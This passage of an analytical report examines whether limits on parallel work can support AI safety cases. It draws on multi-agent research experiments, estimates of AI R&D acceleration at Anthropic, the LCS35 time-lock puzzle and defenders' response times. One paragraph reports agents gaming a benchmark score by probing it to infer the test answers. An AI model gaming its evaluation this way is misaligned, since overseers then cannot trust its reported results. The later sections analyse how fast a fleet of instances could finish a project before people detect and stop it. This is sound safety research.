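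Single agents already succeeded at the crafting task 56.8% of the time, and the study's most robust finding is that teams tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Some of the decline may therefore have had little to do with the order of the steps. Inability arguments usually concern tasks at which one instance mostly fails. On the three benchmarks below the 45% threshold, the effect of a team ranged from −35% to +80.8%, so an evaluator has little evidence to rely on other than a test of the particular task.

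The researchers also tried teams of up to nine agents. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. None of these results measures speed, and the best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now far behind the frontier.

### Open-ended research by groups of agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project in which agents had much more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked them to improve weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance from only a weaker one. The score is the share of a performance gap that the training recovers, from 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

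Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and analyzed the results in its own workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code.

The researchers let the agents choose their own order of work, because agents had done worse in earlier trials with a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. The agents first ran small experiments to check a doubtful assumption and started full training only if the assumption held up. An analyst who had seen only the fixed sequence could easily have mistaken it for a requirement of the task.

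Nine agents each received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and as a group they scored more than four times the human result. A second group of nine, without these directions, soon converged on a few ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. Copies of a model may think alike, but in this case a short prompt for each agent was enough to raise the group's score substantially.

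The result has several caveats. Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because progress on it has a single objective measure. The agents' best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance.

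The agents also gamed the scoring. Some worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The company also notes in *When AI builds itself* that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

The scores of 0.97 and 0.23 do not measure a speedup either, because the agents put in many hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. Wen and colleagues do not report the comparisons that would matter for the serial-fraction bound, which are with one agent working alone for five days or for the full 800 hours (about 33 days).

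They suggest that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. But each training run in the project took up to two hours. If every run took that long, an eight-hour project would have time for only four rounds of experiments, each building on the results of the last. A very large group could try far more ideas per round, but an experiment with nine agents can't show whether that makes up for having so few rounds.

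Anthropic used a much larger group in September 2026, when about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. That is up to 19,950 agent-hours, or about 2.3 years of nonstop work for one agent. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's report that the agents found no new DNA sequence but flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before.

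A database search is close to ideal for a large group of agents, since they can search different parts at the same time. Working out the function of what they find may be much harder to divide. A biologist's widely shared post argued that spotting such patterns is often the easy part and that explaining them is the real discovery. In early October, the function of the pattern the agents found was still unknown. Human scientists do all the physical experiments in Anthropic's laboratory, so the next steps could not move as fast as the agents.

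Scientists also disputed whether the discovery was original. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery matched his team's unpublished research, which the team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

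Anthropic said that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim*, 2026). Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

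Choosing where to look and what would count as interesting can take people years, and that work may be largely sequential. Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years. If people supplied some of that judgement, the agents' 21 hours cover only the later and more easily divided part of the project. Dividing four years by 21 hours would not give a valid speedup. Measuring how much a group of 950 agents gains over one would require giving a single agent the same search with the same guidance.

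### Growing the group

The controlled experiments compare teams with a single agent but give the teams little or no chance to reorganize the work. The open-ended projects let teams reorganize but have no single-agent comparison, so we can't tell how much the extra agents contributed. An experiment with both features would be much more useful for assessing a serial-fraction bound.

Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, proposes an experiment in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to learn how much research can speed up as the number of AI researchers grows. The experiment would give larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined research problem and measure their progress over a fixed period. Trammell suggests the problem of making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more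 efficient.

Beyond some team size, additional agents would mostly duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating. The experimenters would look for that point, then improve the agents' software and coordination tools to see how far it moves. The second stage may matter more for a safety case, because a group of 100 agents that gains nothing from 900 more with today's tools might gain a great deal after someone writes a better way to share results.

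Trammell warns that it is easy to confuse two reasons why progress may slow: too many agents are working at once, or later improvements are harder to find than early ones. A larger group reaches the hard improvements sooner, so it will seem to gain less from its extra members. One way to separate the effects would be to compare 10 agents working for 100 hours with 100 agents working for 10 hours, so that both groups put in 1,000 agent-hours. If the smaller group got further, the difference would come from having more time to build on its own results.

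Trammell wrote in July 2026 that the question had "barely been studied". None of the experiments above matches the one he proposes. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the number of agents, but only up to nine, and made them share a budget. Wen and colleagues used nine agents throughout. Trammell's proposal resembles the measurements that Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 for the Hivemind worry.

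The groups would have to be large, since a method that helps only with 500 or more agents would not show up in a test with 50. A company that trains frontier models could afford this. At the weak-to-strong project's rate of $22 per agent-hour, running groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents for 100 hours each would cost about $2.4 million. Repeating each run several times to account for chance would multiply that cost.

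## Measurements of AI research at Anthropic

Nobody appears to have run Trammell's experiment, but Anthropic has used a bottleneck argument in a safety judgement. In April 2026 it found that its model Claude Mythos Preview was not speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. One of its reasons was that even a large gain in its employees' productivity would raise the overall pace of progress only modestly. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer using such an argument to support a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

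Unlike the five-step argument, the case concerns everything AI contributes to research, including help for human researchers, and not just the effect of running more copies. The people debating it also rarely use that argument's strict serial fraction. They mostly use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far more of one input, such as code, can make up for a shortage of another, such as judgement or computing power. When the elasticity is zero, extra code can't make up for any shortage of judgement, and Amdahl's formula applies. The higher the elasticity, the less a shortage of one input limits research.

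### Why research might have bottlenecks

Steve Newman wrote the 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* in response to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and makes it much faster within a few years. Newman objects to treating research progress as the product of a few factors, such as how fast researchers can set up experiments and how well they choose them, which implies that doubling any one factor doubles progress. He argues that AI research consists of many different activities, and that speeding up some of them won't always make up for bottlenecks in others.

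If half of a project's time goes on coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.8 for the whole project. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. If progress were instead the product of coding speed and another factor, making coding ten times faster would make progress ten times faster.

Trammell's July 2026 model has a less rigid limit. The tools for dividing up work cap how much a larger research workforce can achieve, but better tools can raise that cap. If the tools stop improving, research stops speeding up, however many researchers join. If they improve slowly, research speeds up only as fast as they do. If they improve faster than the workforce grows, the cap never limits research.

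Human attention is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes engineers who now direct and review code instead of typing it. If a person has to read each change before the company uses it, a model that writes code faster mostly increases the number of changes waiting for review.

### The April 2026 finding

Anthropic set out its argument in the system card for Mythos Preview. The threshold for concern was AI doubling the overall pace of AI progress. In a March survey, the median employee reported a fourfold gain in output, according to a note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR.

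The card estimated that doubling progress would need "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", and the observed uplift was fourfold. Taken literally, the estimate means that employees would have to become about 40 times as productive before progress doubled. Ryan Greenblatt quotes it in his Redwood Research reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

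Anthropic has not published the method behind the estimate, so outsiders can only work out what kind of bottleneck would produce it. One possibility is that part of the research process doesn't speed up at all, as in Amdahl's formula. That part would take about 49% of the time, and progress could never be more than 2.05 times as fast. Another possibility is that the pace of progress rises by about 14% each time productivity doubles. A fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.3 times as fast in the second.

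As further grounds, the card said that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering and not in research judgement, and that the model could not replace senior researchers. It also considered whether AI had already sped up progress. Anthropic reasoned that if it had, earlier models must have been responsible, and "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing". Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

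The survey is weak evidence for any of these conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In an earlier METR study, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The April card gave few details about its survey, so readers couldn't tell what employees meant by a fourfold gain.

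### Faster workers and more workers

A fourfold gain could mean several things, and this ambiguity is central to Greenblatt's reply. He prefers to measure serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, for a company without AI to be as well off as it is now with AI. If they would have to work four times as fast, the company's serial labour acceleration is 4.

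Parallel labour acceleration compares AI's help with a larger workforce. A parallel acceleration of 4 means that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees with similar skills and knowledge. Greenblatt considers this much less useful than a serial acceleration of 4. The 1,000-hour project, with its 100 sequential hours, shows why:

| Multiple | One worker at this multiple of normal speed | This many workers at normal speed |
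|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 hours | 325 hours |
| 10 | 100 hours | 190 hours |
| 100 | 10 hours | 109 hours |

A faster worker gets through the sequential steps faster too, so a serial-fraction bound limits parallel acceleration but not serial acceleration.

A third measure, which employees answering a survey might have had in mind, is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can be very high even when AI adds little value. If someone uses AI to make 50 charts that they would never have made by hand, the week's work would have taken far longer without AI, but the charts might be worth little to the company.

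To estimate how much serial acceleration would double AI progress, Greenblatt starts with research and development, which depends on labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, C:

Research speed = L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and its elasticity of substitution is 1. If labour and computing power both grow tenfold, research goes ten times faster. If only labour grows, research speeds up by less, but the speedup has no upper limit.

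The calculation then takes three steps:

1. With computing power unchanged, a serial acceleration of 4 makes research 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.15, times as fast.
2. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.
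3. For overall progress to double, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a serial acceleration of about 5.3.

This is far below 40. Under the same formula, a 40-fold serial acceleration would make overall progress about 5.4 times as fast, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. He adds that the requirement would be around 8 under a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

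The answer depends heavily on the exponents. Greenblatt finds it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7.

| Labour's exponent | Overall progress when labour is 4 times faster | Labour acceleration that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 |

A true fourfold acceleration would already have exceeded Anthropic's threshold under the highest exponent. Even under the lowest exponent, which describes the most severe bottleneck, doubling progress requires only about half the acceleration that Anthropic's estimate implies.

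Greenblatt did not think Anthropic had crossed the threshold in April. His best guess at the real serial acceleration was about 1.55, which by his formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. So he agreed with the card's conclusion but rejected its account of how far Anthropic was from the threshold. He also allowed that Anthropic might have meant that progress would double when answers to this impressionistic survey reached 40. That would be a claim about how much employees exaggerate, and would not imply a severe bottleneck.

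### Eight times as much code

In July, Kwa approached the question using Anthropic's code output, which doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa first considers a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and that these activities only have value in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, researchers could spend all 40 hours on the other work, so they would do twice as much of it and need twice as much code. Code output could therefore double at most, but it went up eightfold.

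The rise looks smaller after adjusting for wordier code. In METR's earlier study, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, which is still more than double the limit. A strict bottleneck would allow a 4.4-fold increase only if coding had taken up at least 77% of researchers' time before AI, and an eightfold increase only if it had taken up at least 87.5%.

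According to a comment on Kwa's note, the limit of 2 assumes that researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, that they divide their time in the way that best advances research, and that they don't write code they don't need. If they write a lot of useless code, code output can rise eightfold without easing the bottleneck.

Kwa then calculates, for different elasticities, how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and how much that would speed up research as a whole. He defines researcher uplift the same way as serial labour acceleration and assumes, conservatively, that AI helps only with coding.

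| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. With a low elasticity, researchers move on to other work as soon as coding gets faster, so only a very large speedup could have produced so much code, and that speedup also frees up a lot of time. With a high elasticity, researchers spend almost all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce it.

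Kwa doubts that the elasticity is below 0.5, since coding would then have to be more than 23 times faster per hour and take up less than 17% of researchers' time. But an elasticity of 0.5 is still a bottleneck, because by his formula even instant coding could then raise a researcher's total output at most fourfold. The code figures are evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, but they are consistent with weaker ones.

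A more realistic version separates routine code from high-stakes code, which AI speeds up less. For example, if routine code used to take half of all coding time, AI might now make it 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. Researcher uplift in this version is between about 2.3 and 2.7, or between 1.8 and 2.1 with the allowance for wordiness. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

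He takes two other objections seriously. AI makes it easy to write code that is barely worth having, and he gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also write code with AI because they enjoy it, even when something else would help the research more.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, gives these objections more weight. He calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. That barely exceeds the strict limit of 2, so on Rush's figures an almost strict bottleneck would fit the data. Rush and Kwa disagree mainly about how much of the new code is useful, and Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to find out.

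Even Kwa's estimate doesn't contradict the April finding. If researchers are effectively 2.5 times faster, Greenblatt's formula puts overall progress at about 1.4 times its old pace. Kwa expects the speed of research and development to double when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. Greenblatt's figure is higher, at 5.3, because he also counts progress from larger training runs.

Kwa finds this less reassuring than Anthropic might, because the company's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, and its computing power is also growing quickly. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be going about five times faster when Anthropic reached the threshold.

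### METR's November assessment

Much more direct evidence came in the autumn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

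METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

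METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. A company can therefore speed up a great deal while people still do some of the most important work. METR had said that the February risk report overlooked this possibility.

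METR's findings on bottlenecks are the most relevant to the April argument and the hardest to check. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to rely heavily on its judgement.

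On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version of the August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In April, Anthropic had described its acceleration as "well short of" a doubling.

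### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July, sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

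*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable, though METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides. METR also compared recent progress with the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which could be higher.

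Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If overall progress has doubled while computing power has grown at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the labour speedup must be the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Allowing for this, she estimates a labour speedup of about 10 times, which she stresses is very uncertain.

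Like Greenblatt, she means that everyone works as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If she is right, there may well be a limit on what extra workers can add, and AI got around it by making the existing workers faster.

Anthropic's employees now informally report a gain of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. These reports have the same weaknesses as the March survey. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a better method. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a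 speedup of 1.8. The pilot covered only a narrow engineering task and had no comparison with people working unaided, but it suggests that newer models help researchers considerably more than those from the start of the year.

### Other causes of the acceleration

Some of the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have been later to benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models.

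METR partly allows for this, since it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell whether METR has ruled out nostalgebraist's explanation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects instead that METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, while researchers also need computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

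By Greenblatt's formula, doubling overall progress takes a serial labour acceleration of 5.3 if computing power for experiments grows as usual, but only 3 if the company also has twice as much of it as it otherwise would. How much of this progress to credit to AI is partly a matter of definition, because AI's help is what makes the extra computing power worth buying. For a safety argument, the cause matters less than how fast progress is overall. A developer that treats computing power as a fixed bottleneck assumes that it will not buy more, even though faster researchers give it a good reason to.

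### How much of the April argument survives

METR's assessment does not refute the April finding, because that finding was about Mythos Preview and Anthropic was using newer models by October. Greenblatt and Kwa, who both questioned the finding's reasoning, also estimated less than a doubling. Greenblatt later underestimated the acceleration himself. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year.

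Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a tenfold increase in uplift. Since March, the uplift that employees report has risen threefold, from about 4x to about 12x, and progress now seems to be about twice as fast as before. If the two surveys are comparable, the bottleneck was smaller than estimated.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The next table shows how fast overall progress would be if the gains that employees report were real serial acceleration, under the two readings of Anthropic's April estimate and under Greenblatt's formula.

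| Reported gain | April estimate, with a part that never speeds up | April estimate, with slow steady growth | Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 5.4 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes every figure in the middle row, so its estimate of the overall pace can't show which account is right. If employees exaggerate their gains, as Greenblatt thought they did in April, the acceleration is lower and the bottleneck is milder than the first two columns imply.

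Further acceleration would be more informative. Under the first reading, part of the research process never speeds up, so progress can't go much more than twice as fast as before, and Anthropic is already close to that limit. METR saw no obvious obstacle to exceeding that limit within a year. If the same index were rising three or four times as fast by late 2027, without a matching increase in computing power, the first reading would be wrong.

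None of these measurements isolates the effect of running more copies. Between April and October, Anthropic's researchers got better models, and probably also more instances and more computing power for experiments. To separate these effects, the company would need an experiment like Trammell's.

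## A correct bound limits time, not harm: what a safety case must add

Suppose the developer is right that the 1,000-hour project contains 100 hours of steps that must happen in order, that nobody will find a way around them, and that no other route to the outcome is faster. Then, however many instances work on the project, they can finish at most ten times as fast as one instance.

One instance working day and night still finishes in 41.7 days, and a thousand instances finish in 4.2. Whether the difference matters depends on what other people can do in the meantime.

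### Hours against response time

Suppose the project does harm only once it is complete, and defenders can stop it before then. If they need a week from the day it starts, they can stop a single instance with almost five weeks to spare. A thousand instances would finish nearly three days before the defenders are ready, so a speedup of only tenfold is enough to make the project dangerous. If the defenders need only a day, they can stop the thousand instances too.

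| Instances | Days to finish | Defenders need 7 days | Defenders need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7 | 34.7 days to spare | 40.7 days to spare |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.9 days to spare | 6.9 days to spare |
| 14 | 6.8 | 0.2 days too late | 5.8 days to spare |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.5 days too late | 3.5 days to spare |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 2.8 days too late | 3.2 days to spare |

Fourteen instances are enough to beat defenders who need a week. Increasing the fleet to a thousand saves only another 2.6 days. A developer who asked only whether thousands of instances add much to a hundred would miss the point at which the fleet becomes fast enough to beat those defenders, which lies between 10 and 14 instances.

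Even a cap of 2 is too high if one instance would need eight days and the defenders need a week.

Response times also vary, and the harm comes from the slow ones. Suppose they are exponentially distributed with an average of two days. The chance that the defenders are too late is then about one in a billion against a single instance and 12% against a thousand. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case set a yearly limit of one in ten million. With one attempt a year by a thousand instances, the average response time would have to fall to about six hours to meet that limit. Real response times won't follow this distribution exactly, but defenders who are fast enough on average can still often be too late.

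Defenders also can't start responding until they notice something. If the first visible sign comes 80 hours into the group's project, they have about 21 hours left, and a one-day response is too slow. An analyst therefore needs to know when the visible steps occur, as well as how long the whole sequence takes.

Stopping the instances may only interrupt the project. If somebody has saved the results of the first 80 hours, another group can continue from them a month later and finish in less than a day. A delay prevents harm only if somebody uses it to permanently remove the opportunity to cause that harm.

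### The puzzle that was supposed to take 35 years

A bound on the number of sequential steps can be correct even when the estimate of how long they will take is wrong. The best-documented case is LCS35, a time-lock puzzle based on repeated squaring. Ron Rivest set it in April 1999 to keep a time capsule at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science shut for about 35 years. Solving it takes roughly 80 trillion squarings in a row.

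Rivest explained the 35-year figure in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer running a Java program could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. He expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, for a total speedup of about 65 times. The estimate also assumed that the solver never stopped and replaced the computer every year, according to ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017). At the 1999 speed, the job would have taken about 850 years, so the 35-year figure depended largely on his forecast of computer speeds.

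Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015. He replaced the Java code with a free arithmetic library written in C and ran it on one core of his home computer. He had the answer on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, puts the computation at three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, gives three and a half years. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* mentions that holidays and power cuts interrupted his computer, which may explain the difference.

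A group called Cryptophage, led by the former Intel engineer Simon Peffers, started in mid-March 2019 and finished on 10 May. It ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a single task.

Dividing the 80 trillion squarings by these running times gives each solver's approximate speed:

| | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
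|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 850 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2019 | 66,000 | 38 years |
| Fabrot | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage | 15 million | 2 months |

Fabrot's home computer was about 12 times faster than the forecast for 2019, and Cryptophage's chip was about 230 times faster. Neither solver skipped a squaring or spread the sequence over many machines. Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that each squaring took far fewer resources than he had predicted. He had not foreseen that chips like Cryptophage's would be so good and so easy to get. Part of the error may have been there from the start, because he based the forecast on a Java program and Fabrot found a faster one.

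Rivest described the forecast as within a factor of two, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. That is generous, because nobody is known to have been working on it for most of that time. Fabrot told only very close friends about his attempt, fearing that somebody with a faster processor would overtake him. Cryptophage almost did, starting more than three years after him and finishing 25 days later. Defenders facing a long sequential project have the same problem, because even if they are sure that nobody has started yet, the time they have left depends on the fastest machine anyone might use.

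The same mistake could also undermine the one-day response in the example. If each step ran 4.2 times faster, the 100 sequential hours would shrink to about 24, leaving the defenders no margin. A six-month forecast has much less time to go wrong than a 35-year one, but either can be wrong if it relies on timings of the wrong software. Physical waits avoid this problem because faster software doesn't shorten them.

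Rivest set a replacement puzzle in 2019 with 2<sup>56</sup> squarings, about 900 times as many as the original. It would take about 150 years at Cryptophage's speed. In his talk he gave a target of 50 years, but MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says only that it should take at least 15. A safety case should probably include a similar margin in the minimum times it quotes.

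### When safety depends on a response

A developer who argues that a thousand instances can't finish a project before people notice it and shut it down is making a control argument rather than an inability argument, because the argument relies on those people as a safeguard.

The bound is still useful in a control argument, as a fire door is in a building. A door that holds back a fire for 30 minutes protects people who can get out in 10, but approving the building also requires knowing how long people take to get out.

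Some deadlines don't depend on anyone's response. In the Ethereum lottery, participants would have had to contribute their values by a set time, whether or not anybody suspected cheating. A bound that exceeds such a deadline can still support a pure inability argument, but few serious harms have a deadline of this kind.

Goemans and colleagues' template already mixes the two kinds of argument, although its title calls it an inability argument. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which evaluators can list and test, and novel ones, which they can't. For novel attacks the developer provides evidence of three things:

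1. It monitors the model, how people use it and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government agencies and specialist companies.
2. It has a protocol for revising the safety case if monitoring turns up a new risk.
3. It has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline quickly if the case is failing.

The template lists two defeaters for this branch. Harm might happen faster than the people monitoring can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. Goemans and colleagues leave both to a fuller safety case.

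A serial bound could help with the first defeater by showing that no attack can be faster than the response. But an analyst can calculate a minimum time only for an attack whose steps somebody has described, and this branch of the template covers attacks that nobody has imagined.

Evidence about the response has to cover noticing the project, deciding to act and stopping it. Developers have published most about stopping. OpenAI described its halting system in November, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop the output of a model in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

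Thirty-five seconds is negligible next to 100 hours, but it is measured from when somebody gives the order. If staff take three days to notice the project and 30 hours to agree on what to do, they are too late, however quickly the machines stop. The automatic stop is more valuable because it doesn't wait for anyone to decide, although it covers only one kind of warning sign. Neither method works on copies that the company doesn't control. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take an open-source model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. A stolen model would pose the same problem.

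### A fragment of a safety case

The fragment below sets out what the developer of the example project would have to show. Its top claim is that, until 30 June 2027, the developer will permanently stop the project before any group of up to 1,000 instances on its servers can complete it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Testable now, or expert judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
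| Routes | The developer has considered every feasible route to the outcome. | Independent specialists list routes. Evaluators block each favourite and let instances look for others. | Nobody has thought of the fastest route. | Judgement. Tests can reveal a missing route but can't prove that none is missing. |
| Minimum time | At today's speed, every route takes at least 100 hours in sequence. | A map of the steps and their dependencies, timings for each step, and failed attempts by paid experts to shorten them. | A step is unnecessary, or somebody has already published its result. | Evaluators can test the timings. Whether each step is necessary is mostly judgement. |
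| Speed | Until the case expires, every route takes at least 50 hours. | Timings on the fastest available hardware and software, with an allowance for a doubling of speed. | A new model, chip or program more than doubles the speed. | Evaluators can test current speed. Future speed is judgement. |
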